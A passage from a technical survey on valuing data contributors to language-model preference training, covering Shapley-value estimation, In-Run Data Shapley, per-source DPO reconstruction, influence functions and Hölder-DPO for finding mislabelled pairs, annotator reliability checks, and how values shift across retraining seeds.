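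Using the same orders for everybody doesn't weaken the bound for any one contributor. But the 95 per cent confidence level applies to each contributor separately, so up to five of the 100 estimates could be expected to be off by more than a point. To be 95 per cent sure of all 100 at once, the developer can divide δ by 100, which raises the requirement to 1,659 orders and 165,900 runs.

The bound is pessimistic because it uses only the range. If the developer knows the standard deviation σ of a contributor's marginal contributions, Chebyshev's inequality gives m ≥ σ²/(δε²), or 80 orders when σ is two points. Developers seldom know σ in advance. They could estimate it from the sample and assume the errors follow a normal distribution, as Castro et al. did in an earlier method. Maleki and colleagues object that this assumption is exact only for infinitely many samples, and that nobody can tell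 how far off it is for a finite number without knowing the actual distribution. The objection is strongest for a contributor whose labels matter greatly in a few rare groups, since a modest sample may include none of those groups.

In practice people settle for much less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which prices sources of training data for language models, uses 64 orders, trains a proxy model in place of the real one and stores every group's score for reuse. With r = 0.2, the bound for 64 orders guarantees only that the error is below 3.4 points. Storing scores saves a lot of work when there are few sources, because the same groups recur. With nine sources, 64 orders pass through 576 groups, counting repeats, but only 511 distinct groups exist. Sampling becomes worthwhile only with more than nine sources.

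A fixed margin of error also becomes less useful as players are added, because their values shrink. If 100 contributors share a gain of 9 points, their average value is 0.09 points, and an error of one point is eleven times as large. The bound would require about nine million orders to keep the error within a tenth of that average value.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* derives how fast this shrinkage happens for whole datasets. It follows one dataset while more and more others, drawn at random from a common population, join the game. With n datasets, the value of the one that stays fixed is close to

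(its size / average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / n,

where c measures how far it differs from the population in a direction that affects the utility. The last factor falls roughly as log n / n. Going from 10 datasets to 100 divides the value by about 5.5, and going to 1,000 divides it by about 38. An estimator therefore needs an error that shrinks faster than log n / n, or its errors will eventually swamp the values. The formula could also serve as a cheap check on sampled estimates in games too large to solve exactly. It assumes, however, that utility depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data and not on the amount, so more data of the same kind would bring no gain. That is doubtful for preference data, at least while the groups are small.

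### Spending the runs on small groups

Sampled orders visit groups of every size equally often, which may waste computation. In *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023) treat single training examples as players and sort the groups by size. Adding one example to a group of thousands can hardly change the model, so a few samples are enough to estimate its average effect at that size. For a class of simple models that includes regularised regression, they prove that the number of samples needed at group size k is proportional to 1/k². Training on large groups also takes the most computation, so sampling fewer of them saves more than sampling fewer small ones.

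Their δ-Shapley value goes further, using only small to medium-sized groups. It leaves out large groups because a single example barely affects them, and the smallest because models trained on so little data are mostly noise. On classification tasks it ran up to 9.9 times as fast as ordinary sampling, and its values correlated with the ordinary ones at 0.84 to 0.98.

The argument is weaker for people than for examples, because someone who supplied a fifth of all labels can still change the model when they join a large group. A developer's arbitrary choices also have the most effect in small groups, as C's change of sign under the rule for groups of one showed, so a method that relies on small groups gives those choices more weight.

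Each group a developer samples still needs a score. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) gets the score by merging existing models instead of training a new one. Its error bound has two parts. The Hoeffding term shrinks as the number of sampled orders grows. The approximation error grows roughly with the square of the number of datasets, and more sampling doesn't reduce it. Sampling also can't reduce the approximation error of any other substitute that uses less compute than training, so each substitute needs a separate test against models actually trained on the groups.

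### Credit along a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining entirely. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each step of a single training run as a small game.

At each step, training computes a gradient for every example in the current batch. The gradient is the direction in weight space that would raise the loss on that example fastest, so the model moves the opposite way. Writing g for a gradient, w for the weights and η for the learning rate, the update is

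new w = w − η × (sum of g over the batch).

The players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset is the amount by which the loss on a chosen target example would fall if only that subset had updated the weights. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that negative numbers are good.) Because each step is small, the fall is close to η times the dot product of the target's gradient with the subset's summed gradients. That is a plain sum with one term per example, so an example makes the same marginal contribution to every subset and there is nothing to average. Its Shapley value for the step is

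η × (g_target · g_example),

and its value for the whole run is the total over all the steps in which it appeared.

In a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient of (2, 1), a training example with gradient (1, 1) gets a value of 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.3, because changing the weights to reduce the example's loss also reduces the target's loss. An example with gradient (−1, 0) gets −0.2. The formula matches the ideal version of TracIn, an older attribution method that nobody had derived as a Shapley value.

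This first-order formula ignores interactions within a batch. If ten near-identical examples all push the weights the same way, the tenth push may help less than the first. A second-order version therefore subtracts

(η²/2) × g_example · H · (sum of g over the batch),

where H describes how the target's loss curves around the current weights. Near copies of an example make this term larger, so each copy gets less credit. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order formula generally estimated the change in loss at a step with an error below 10 per cent, and the second-order version with an error below 4 per cent.

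Computing a separate gradient for each example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the dot products of gradients without computing the gradients themselves. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input a and the derivative b of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so the dot product of two gradients is (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂). Training already computes every a and b, so the developer only has to add the target example to the batch and compute this product. The first-order values add almost nothing to the running time, and the second-order values roughly double it.

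In their main test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, with the copyrighted material removed. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative values, although the Pile's makers had already filtered the collection. When the researchers removed those texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps. The values also changed during training. When the target was a mathematical text, the value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally close to zero, while scientific papers provided most of the benefit.

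These results concern single texts used for pretraining, not preference labels. The formulas require only a loss with gradients, so a developer could also apply them to a reward model's loss or the DPO loss. They would also make it easy to value a person's contribution. Both formulas are linear in the example's own gradient, so the values of one person's labels add up to exactly the value that person would have as a single player. Shapley values from retraining don't add up this way, which is why A and B were worth 12.67 points as individuals and 12.5 as a firm.

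### Credit for this model or for models in general

In-Run Data Shapley divides the fall in loss over a single training run among the examples, and their shares add up to that fall, apart from approximation error. At each step, "without C" means without C's examples in that step only, so the weights at the start of the step still reflect the effects of C's earlier labels. C's total therefore doesn't predict how a model trained without C would perform, and it isn't an approximation to the value that retraining would give.

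Retraining-based values average over models the developer could have trained on different groups. Watson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an example's contribution to one released model and its expected contribution over many possible training runs. Wang and colleagues argue that people usually care about the model in use. That seems right for an investigator who wants to know which labels contributed to a fault in a deployed system. A manager deciding whom to hire for the next round of labelling needs to know how someone's labels affect models in general, and Wang and colleagues recommend retraining for that purpose.

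The difference matters for pay as well. If two annotators supply identical labels, In-Run Data Shapley gives a higher value to the one whose labels are used early in the run, when the loss is falling quickly, than to the one whose labels are used after the model has learned the same thing. The values accurately describe that run, but the annotators could fairly call the difference luck. A developer could average the values over several runs with the data in different orders, though this requires the extra runs.

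The method also has practical limits. The target set must exist before training starts, because the products use the model's weights at every step. A developer who saved intermediate versions of the model can still approximate the values afterwards. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. Wang and colleagues use the same formulas as an approximation when training with Adam and report that this worked in their experiments. The target measure must also be a smooth loss. A count of refusals has no useful gradient, so a developer who cares about refusals has to find a loss that tracks them.

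### One trained model per source

In *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann keep the original game, in which v(S) is the quality of a model trained on the group S, but calculate the groups' scores from models trained on one source each. The method requires the developer to change how it trains models.

Ordinary preference training pools all the sources and uses the base model π₀ as the reference throughout. In sequential training, the developer trains on source 1 with π₀ as the reference, then trains the resulting model on source 2 with that same model as the new reference, and so on through the group.

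The DPO loss depends on the model only through log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference. The changes that minimise the loss for source i are therefore the same whatever the reference was. Call them fᵢ(x, y). Training on source i turns any reference model into a new model with

log π_new(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + fᵢ(x, y) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

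The last term keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Each further source adds its own f in the same way, so after training on every source in S,

log π_S(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ fᵢ(x, y) + a prompt term,

where the sum runs over the sources in S. A sum is the same in any order, and so the final model doesn't depend on which source came first.

The developer can read fᵢ from πᵢ, the model trained on source i alone, because log πᵢ − log π₀ equals fᵢ apart from a prompt term. Substituting this gives a score for any group:

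score_S(x, y) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ].

The score differs from the group model's log-probability by a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the base model and n trained models are enough to compare responses for all 2ⁿ groups.

Suppose the base model has a preference gap of 0.2 on one held-out pair, meaning that the log-probability of the preferred response is 0.2 higher than that of the rejected one. Models trained separately on sources 1, 2 and 3 have gaps of 1.0, −0.4 and −0.3, so the sources change the gap by +0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. For sources 1 and 2 together, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4. Adding source 3 lowers the gap to −0.1, so the model now favours the rejected response.

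| Sources in the group | Gap | Favours the preferred response? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | yes |
| 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | −0.4 | no |
| 3 | −0.3 | no |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | yes |
| 1, 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2, 3 | −0.9 | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.1 | no |

If the utility were the gap itself, each source's Shapley value would be its own change (0.8, −0.6 and −0.5). If the utility is 1 when the model favours the preferred response and 0 otherwise, the values are 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3. Sources 2 and 3 get the same value, although source 2 changed the gap more, because either of them alone reverses the base model's choice, and neither can do so alone once source 1 is present. The log-probabilities add up, but most useful measures of quality don't, so the developer still has to average over groups. This averaging takes only arithmetic on stored numbers. The developer can also compute Banzhaf or leave-one-out values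 from the same models without further training.

### How well the reconstruction works

The derivation assumes that training finds the exact optimum for each source, and that the source's preferences determine f for every possible response. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions, so Tamine and colleagues compared reconstructed groups with groups they had trained.

They used nine UltraFeedback sources and the base models SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, the smallest of which has 135 million parameters. They took one group of three sources, one of six and one of all nine, trained on each group's sources sequentially in three orders, and measured the preference gaps on 512 held-out pairs. They also repeated one of those orders with three random seeds to measure how much the gaps varied between runs. Neither changing the order of the sources nor replacing the trained model with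 the formula ever moved the gaps by more than twice this variation. The main tests used IPO, a close relative of DPO. A repeat with DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

On this evidence, nine training runs can replace 511, with errors about as large as the noise developers already accept when they train a model once. For SmolLM with all nine sources, gaps differed by up to 0.90 on average between repeated runs of the same procedure, enough to change the odds between two responses by a factor of about 2.5. An error that large would swamp the worked example above. But most real gaps seem to be much wider. In a separate comparison of two training procedures on the same model, an average difference of 1.30 changed the favoured response in only 3 per cent of pairs.

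These tests measure errors in gaps, not in Shapley values. Errors in separate groups may cancel in the average, or they may all push one source's value in the same direction. A game with three sources has only seven non-empty groups, so a practical check would be to train a model for each group and compare the resulting Shapley values with the estimated ones.

### What the nine sources were worth

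Tamine and colleagues then valued the sources by how well each group chose among the 16 candidate responses to each prompt. Three reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM, graded the choices. The researchers put the models' scores on a common scale and computed the exact average over all 512 groups, including the empty one.

ShareGPT and UltraChat, the two sources that stood apart under UltraRM, both consist of chatbot conversations. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, several sources had values near zero, including most of the four drawn from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions.

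A value near zero has several possible explanations. The researchers kept the sources at their original, unequal sizes, so a value reflects both the quality and the quantity of the preferences. The held-out prompts came from the same nine sources, so a source with few of these prompts had fewer chances to show an effect. The candidates were also at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to show differences in how a model develops a long answer.

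The first version valued four of these sources with SmolLM, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. ShareGPT had the highest value for helpfulness and a slightly positive one for harmlessness. Evol-Instruct, a set of prompts rewritten by a language model to be harder, raised helpfulness but had the most negative value for harmlessness. UltraChat contributed mainly to harmlessness. For each group, the researchers combined the small sets of added weights from each training run and had the merged model write new responses to 128 prompts. Adding weights is not the same as adding log-probabilities, so the derivation doesn't cover these merged models, and the results deserve less confidence than the later ones.

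### From nine sources to many people

The revised method scores only complete responses that already exist. A language model writes one token at a time, and the right probability for the next token depends on the total probability of all the continuations that could follow it. The formula can score each continuation separately, but it gives no quick way to add them all up. Combining the models' probabilities at each token and rescaling them generally produces a different model from the one the formula defines. A developer therefore can't use the method to generate new answers from a reconstructed group's model, which many safety tests require.

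The values also describe sequential training, while developers usually pool their data. Tamine and colleagues compared the two procedures on SmolLM. The gaps differed by 1.2 to 1.43 times the ordinary variation between runs, and the models favoured different responses in 1.3 per cent of held-out pairs with three sources and 3.0 per cent with nine. These differences are small, but they grew with the number of sources, and a company may have hundreds of annotators.

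Sequential training differs more fundamentally from pooled training when contributors agree with each other. Suppose A and B have identical preferences, and training on either one's labels raises a gap by 0.8. With ideal pooled training, using both sets of labels also raises it by 0.8, because the second set contains nothing new. With sequential training, using both raises it by 1.6, because each stage starts afresh from the last model. The scores then no longer reflect the overlap between A and B. The overlap can affect their values only through the utility, for example when the model already picks the right response and a wider gap makes no difference. Sequential values could therefore overstate what repetitive contributors add to a pooled model.

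The players in these experiments were nine sets of prompts, each with a common origin, rather than people. The sets differed in subject matter and style, but GPT-4 had scored the answers in all of them, so the experiments include no careless annotators, dissenters or conflicts of taste.

With individual annotators as the players, a developer with 100 annotators would still need only 100 training runs instead of 73,800, and could then sample thousands of orders with little extra computation. But one annotator's 200 labels are too few to show how that person would judge most other prompts, so a model trained on them alone would estimate f poorly. The formula then adds these estimates together. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in the sum for 100 annotators is ten times the error for one, whereas in pooled training other people's labels can offset errors in one person's.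 Treating each labelling firm or team as a single player would give every model more data, but the developer would then learn only the value of the whole group, not of each member.

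## Can the values show who improves a model and who degrades it?

One person's 200 labels are too few to train a useful model. A developer can instead train a single model on everyone's labels, estimate how each label affected it, and add up each person's estimates.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose a reward model's weights minimise the average loss over n preference pairs, and the developer gives one pair a small extra weight ε. The best weights then shift at a rate of −H⁻¹g. Here g is the gradient of the loss on that pair, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on the target set gives the score that Min and colleagues use:

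influence = −g_target · H⁻¹g.

A positive score means that extra weight on the pair would raise the loss on the target set, whereas a positive Shapley value based on accuracy marks a helpful contribution. Suppose a model has two weights, the target gradient is (2, 1), and the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. A pair with gradient (1, 1) scores −(2 × 1 + 1 × ¼) = −2.25, so it helps, while a pair with gradient (−1, 0) scores +2, so it does harm. In-Run Data Shapley adds up similar dot products at every training step, but without the curvature matrix H.

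Removing a pair is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in target loss is −influence/n. In a set of 15,000 pairs, dropping the helpful pair would raise the loss by 2.25/15,000, or 0.00015. Influence is a straight-line estimate of the leave-one-out effect. It isn't a Shapley value, because it measures only a small change to the full group and doesn't average over smaller groups. Like leave-one-out, it gives little credit to labels that repeat one another. The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so only experiments can show how well the estimate works for language models.

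Reversing a label reverses the sign of its influence, because the two possible labels push the score gap in opposite directions. So unless the influence is zero, one label for each pair counts as helpful and the other as harmful, and the target set determines which. Searching for harmful labels by influence is close to looking for labels that conflict with the target set.

### Finding reversed labels

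Min and colleagues tested the method on labels they had corrupted themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one version they reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B. For target sets they used 2,629 pairs whose preferred response was helpful and short, and 171 whose preferred response was helpful and free of flattery.

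The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label is scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods that flag outliers or labels the reward model predicts with low confidence. At the same rate of false alarms, influence also had a higher detection rate than GPT-4o, by 5.3 per cent for length and 14.8 per cent for sycophancy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current language model might do better.

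An AUC of 0.8 is good enough to choose which labels to check first, but not to delete labels without checking them. If the scores of reversed and untouched labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the 984 reversed labels in the length experiment (787) also flags about 5,100 untouched labels.

The results depended heavily on the target set. Fifty suitable pairs were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when Min and colleagues took the target set from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset. They had also built each target set to expose a bias they already knew about. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who suspects length bias can look for it with a small target set, but not that influence would reveal a bias nobody had thought of.

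The method also found errors in the original labels. People reviewed the 100 pairs it rated most harmful using the target set of short responses, and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. They judged 13 of 100 random pairs mislabelled. Deleting the flagged pairs would have removed many mistakes, but also 38 labels the reviewers thought were correct.

The computation is manageable because Min and colleagues approximate H and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and scoring the pairs afterwards took 92 seconds. Once the gradients are stored, a developer could score the same labels against several target sets and see whose labels look harmful under all of them.

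### A simulated expert and a simulated beginner

Min and colleagues also tested whether influence could help a poor labeller imitate a good one. The expert, Alice, and the non-expert, Bob, were both formulas. Each calculated a weighted total of four scores that HelpSteer2's human raters had given each response (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and chose the response with the higher total. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 respectively, so verbosity lowered a response's total. Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs, using five sets of poorer weights in separate trials, and Alice labelled a target set of 432 pairs.

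The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used influence to sort the labels into helpful and harmful ones. They then fitted a classifier to separate the two groups by their four scores, and used the result to adjust Bob's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent, while two simpler methods of sorting the labels lowered it.

However, the accuracy of the reward model trained on Bob's labels rose by only 2.2 per cent. A labeller can apparently improve a lot without changing the model much, which makes it hard to infer a person's skill from the model's performance. Bob also supplied every training label, so the experiment doesn't test whether influence can separate one labeller's effect from another's.

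### Finding bad labels without a target set

Influence scores are only as reliable as the target set, which someone has to check. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a method that needs no target set. It trains the language model so that implausible labels have little effect, then uses the trained model's probabilities to find those labels.

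Let g be the model's preference gap in favour of the response that the label marks as better. Ordinary DPO weights the label's effect on the model by σ(−g), which approaches 1 as the label becomes less plausible. The influence formula for Hölder-DPO multiplies this weight by σ(g)^γ, where γ defaults to 2.

| Gap g in favour of the labelled winner | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
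| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

Statisticians call a method *redescending* if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that DPO and four of its variants do not.

The same property lets them estimate how many labels are wrong. If wrong labels hardly affect training, the model fits only the good ones, which make up some fraction ξ of the data. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for label i, divided by the total for all labels. Then

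ξ = (average of pᵢ^γ) / (sum of pᵢ^(1+γ)),

and the estimated share of wrong labels is 1 − ξ. Suppose the model gives eight labels out of ten a probability of 0.9 and the other two a probability near zero. The formula gives ξ = 0.8, so it puts the share of wrong labels at 20 per cent, and the method flags the two least probable. If those two had a probability of 0.4 instead, the estimate would be about 9 per cent, and the method would flag neither.

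The method therefore assumes that a well-trained model gives wrong labels a probability close to zero. That is reasonable for a reversed label on an easy pair, but not when the two texts are about equally good. In a test with 10,000 pairs of generated film-review text, the researchers reversed 40 per cent of the labels. At the default setting, the method estimated that 24 per cent were reversed. Of the labels it flagged, 93 per cent had been reversed, so it found about 55 per cent of all the reversed labels. With γ = 6, the estimate was 41 per cent and the method found about 86 per cent of the reversed labels, but a developer who didn't know the true share would have had no reason to choose 6.

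Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, before any artificial errors were added. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method the researchers tried, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers read the flagged pairs, they found many in which both responses supplied information for a harmful request. A labeller has no right choice between two bad answers, so these pairs are poor evidence against the people who labelled them, though removing them may improve the model.

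A label's probability also does not measure its marginal contribution. A correct label that repeats a thousand others gets a high probability, but removing it would change almost nothing.

### Labelling rules as players

Guan and Koudas (2024), in *WeShap*, come closer to valuing contributors by making the sources of the labels the players. In their classification tasks, these sources are *labelling functions*, rules or models that label some examples and abstain on the rest. To avoid retraining, they use a simplified system in which the functions vote on each training example and a nearest-neighbour model classifies new cases. The utility is the gain in expected accuracy over guessing. For this system they can compute exact Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of functions.

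When one function votes correctly and another votes incorrectly on the same two-class example, the correct vote scores 0.5 and the incorrect vote scores −0.5. If a third function also votes correctly, each correct vote scores 0.31 and the incorrect vote scores −0.44. Each correct vote gets less credit because the other would have provided much of the benefit without it. A function's value is the average of these scores over the training examples nearest to each target case.

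One of their examples shows why accuracy is a poor substitute. Two functions are over 90 per cent accurate and each labels 30 per cent of the data, while a third is about 50 per cent accurate and labels 20 per cent. Dropping the third causes many errors because it labels cases near the boundary between the classes. Likewise, a person who takes the hardest cases could appear no more accurate than chance and still be essential. Using the values to revise the labelling raised final accuracy by 5.0 points on average over earlier methods, and the values also worked well when the final classifier was a neural network.

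The same calculation could estimate each person's value if several people labelled each preference pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that this is rare in public data.

### From labels to people

A developer with a score for every label can add up each person's scores or average them. Suppose contributor F gave 2,000 labels with an average benefit of 0.01, and contributor G gave 50 with an average benefit of 0.02. F's total is 20 and G's is 1. The total is the better guide to what the model would lose without someone's labels, but the average is more useful for choosing whom to hire for the next thousand labels. If the scores of single labels have a standard deviation of 0.1, though, the standard error is 0.002 for F's average and 0.014 for G's, so G's higher average could easily be luck.

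A different problem with totals is that separate effects need not add up to the joint effect, as with the overlapping annotators A and B. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of up to 25 per cent of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual effect with the sum of the individual scores. The summed scores ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 or more on five datasets, but usually understated the size of the effect, as one would expect when examples overlap. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, so good rankings are not guaranteed on other data.

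Koh and colleagues then valued real people, the 380 crowdworkers who had written MultiNLI's 392,702 sentence pairs for training models to recognise whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each worker's summed influence correlated at 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing that worker and retraining. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The scores measure the effect of removing examples, which reverses the sign again. The paper is contradictory about the most prolific worker. In the main text, removing this person's 35,000 examples made the model worse, but according to the appendix, the person lowered performance on many genres.

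No published study appears to have computed Shapley values, or even summed influence scores, for the individual people who labelled a preference dataset. MultiNLI's workers wrote sentences rather than judging responses, and the model was a logistic regression that was only 50.4 per cent accurate on a three-way choice. Tamine and colleagues valued nine sources rather than individual people. *Crowd IQ* (2024) gives individuals Shapley values for their contributions to a group's pooled answers to an intelligence test, but it involves no model training.

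One obstacle is that many public preference datasets don't record who gave which label. MultiPref does. It contains 10,461 comparisons and gives each of its 227 annotators a lasting identifier. A leave-one-out study of it would take 228 training runs. That is feasible for a small reward model, but random variation between runs might hide most annotators' effects.

Such a study would also have to account for the prompts each person received. MultiNLI's workers tended to improve the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation but degrade it on travel writing and government documents, or the reverse, so a different mix of genres in the target set would have changed which workers appeared helpful. With preference pairs, one annotator may get coding questions with a clear best answer while another gets requests for relationship advice. A fair comparison requires assigning prompts at random,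 or at least having everyone label some of the same pairs.

Working conditions also affect the values. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators label three closely matched sets of pairs under different procedures. Their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's standards also drift during a session. A value describes someone's labels on certain prompts with certain tools, and it may not hold for their next job.

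### Agreement and self-consistency

Developers often judge annotators with less effort by checking whether they agree with somebody else, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They can also show an annotator the same pair twice and check whether the answer stays the same.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares these checks using a simple model of effort. An annotator labels a share η of the pairs with care and guesses on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is ½ + cη/2, where c measures how clear the pairs are to both the annotator and the expert. The chance of repeating one's own answer is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The table covers pairs on which 95 per cent of people would choose the same response (c = 0.81) and pairs on which 60 per cent would (c = 0.04), with δ = 0.1 throughout.

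| Check | Always careful | Careful half the time | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert, clear pairs | 90.5% | 70% | 50% |
| Agreement with expert, close pairs | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Self-consistency, either kind | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |

On close pairs, agreement with an expert hardly distinguishes careful annotators from those who guess. For three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator. A company with enough expert time to check that many labels could have the experts label the pairs themselves.

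Self-consistency looks far better in the table, but that result assumes that careful people seldom change their minds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that they often do. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 per cent of nearly identical items. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A 15-point change need not reverse a choice between two responses, so pairwise labels may be steadier. Even so, inconsistency seems too common to prove carelessness.

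Filtering annotators by consistency can also change the standard that the remaining labels reflect. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent group reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer who filters for quality might therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm that nobody chose. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

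Statistical methods can estimate annotators' reliability without an expert or repeated pairs. Huang and colleagues alternate between estimating the most likely true preference on each pair and estimating each annotator's error rates, until the estimates settle. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would mainly have dismissed newcomers.

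*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model being trained to estimate whether each label is right. If that model gives a label a 30 per cent chance of being right and the annotator is 90 per cent reliable, the combined chance is 79 per cent. For a 60 per cent reliable annotator, it is 39 per cent. The method estimates an annotator's reliability by averaging these combined chances over all of that person's labels. In simulations with one or two annotators, the estimates closely followed the amount of noise the researchers added. On MultiPref, the method estimated that most annotators were reliable and a sizeable minority were less so. The researchers warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as right.

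These scores are for real people who labelled preference data, but they do not measure marginal contributions. A person scores higher for matching the consensus, even when their labels add nothing to it.

### Four causes of a low value

A contributor can have a low value because of careless work, hostile work, redundancy or dissent. The developer needs to respond differently to each cause, and quick checks can distinguish some of them.

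| Cause | Leave-one-out value or influence | Agreement with others | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Slightly harmful | Low | Low |
| Hostile work | Harmful, perhaps on one topic only | Low on that topic | High |
| Redundancy | Near zero | High | High |
| Dissent | Harmful if the target set holds the majority view | Low where views differ | High |

Careless labels do less damage than deliberately reversed ones. If the reward model gives one response an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, a reversed label pushes the score gap down with a weight of 0.88. A worker who labels at random pushes it down by 0.88 half the time and up by 0.12 the other half, for an average downward push of 0.38. Random labels therefore make the model less confident, which raises its loss but may leave its accuracy unchanged, so a developer who measures utility by accuracy could miss a careless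 worker. Careless work can also be systematic, and someone who always picks the longer response without reading it will pass every consistency check.

Redundancy is easy to confirm by removing the overlapping contributors all at once. If the model gets much worse, each had a low value only because the others were there. Redundancy affects Shapley values less than it affects leave-one-out values.

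An attacker and an honest member of a minority can have the same figures in every column. Both may answer consistently, disagree with the majority on one subject, and raise the loss on the target set. More accurate Shapley values would not distinguish them, because identical labels have the same effect whatever the contributor's motive. To tell them apart, the developer has to read the labels, check any facts they depend on, and ask the contributors for their reasons.

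## Do the values stay the same when the model is retrained?

Before looking for the cause of a contributor's low value, a developer should check that the value is still low when computed again. A contributor's value can change in three ways even if their labels stay the same.

Retraining with a new random seed changes the order in which the model sees the examples and the starting weights of any newly added layer, so two runs on the same labels give slightly different models with different scores. Each v(S) is therefore noisy, and a marginal contribution contains noise from two scores because it is the difference between them.

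A contributor's value can change when the pool of contributors changes. Suppose a newcomer joins A, B and C from the worked example, and the newcomer's labels teach the model exactly what A's do. A now shares the credit for those labels, so A's Shapley value falls from 6.33 to 3.75 and A's leave-one-out value from 3 to 0.

The developer can also switch to a new base model or training recipe. If A's labels mainly reduced flattery in the old model, and the new base model already avoids flattery, the same labels will improve the new model very little.

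Retraining with a new seed adds error to the estimate of a contributor's value, but the true value stays fixed, so averaging over repeated runs can remove the error. The true value itself changes with a new pool of contributors or a new base model. For example, A's correct value in the larger group is 3.75, and retraining will not return it to 6.33.

### Five seeds, five rankings

In 2022, Wang and Jia measured how much the seed alone changes the values. Their players were 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and they gave a tenth of the images wrong labels. The utility was the accuracy of a small neural network. For each kind of value, they trained the network on each of 50,000 subsets with five seeds, which gave five versions of each image's value from identical data.

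The rank correlation between two versions averaged about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so an image's rank under one seed was almost no help in predicting its rank under another. Fewer than 10 per cent of the images in the top half under one seed stayed there under all five, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. For the Banzhaf value, the average correlation was 0.856.

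Part of that gap comes from the way Wang and Jia estimated the values, as they acknowledge. With 2,000 images, 50,000 subsets make up only 25 orders of arrival, so each Shapley value was the average of about 25 marginal contributions. Their Banzhaf estimator subtracts the average score of the sampled subsets without an image from the average score of those with it, so every image's value draws on all 50,000 scores. The five versions also used the same subsets, so any error from an unlucky choice of subsets was the same in all five and would make the rankings agree even if they were wrong.

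### How many runs does one person need?

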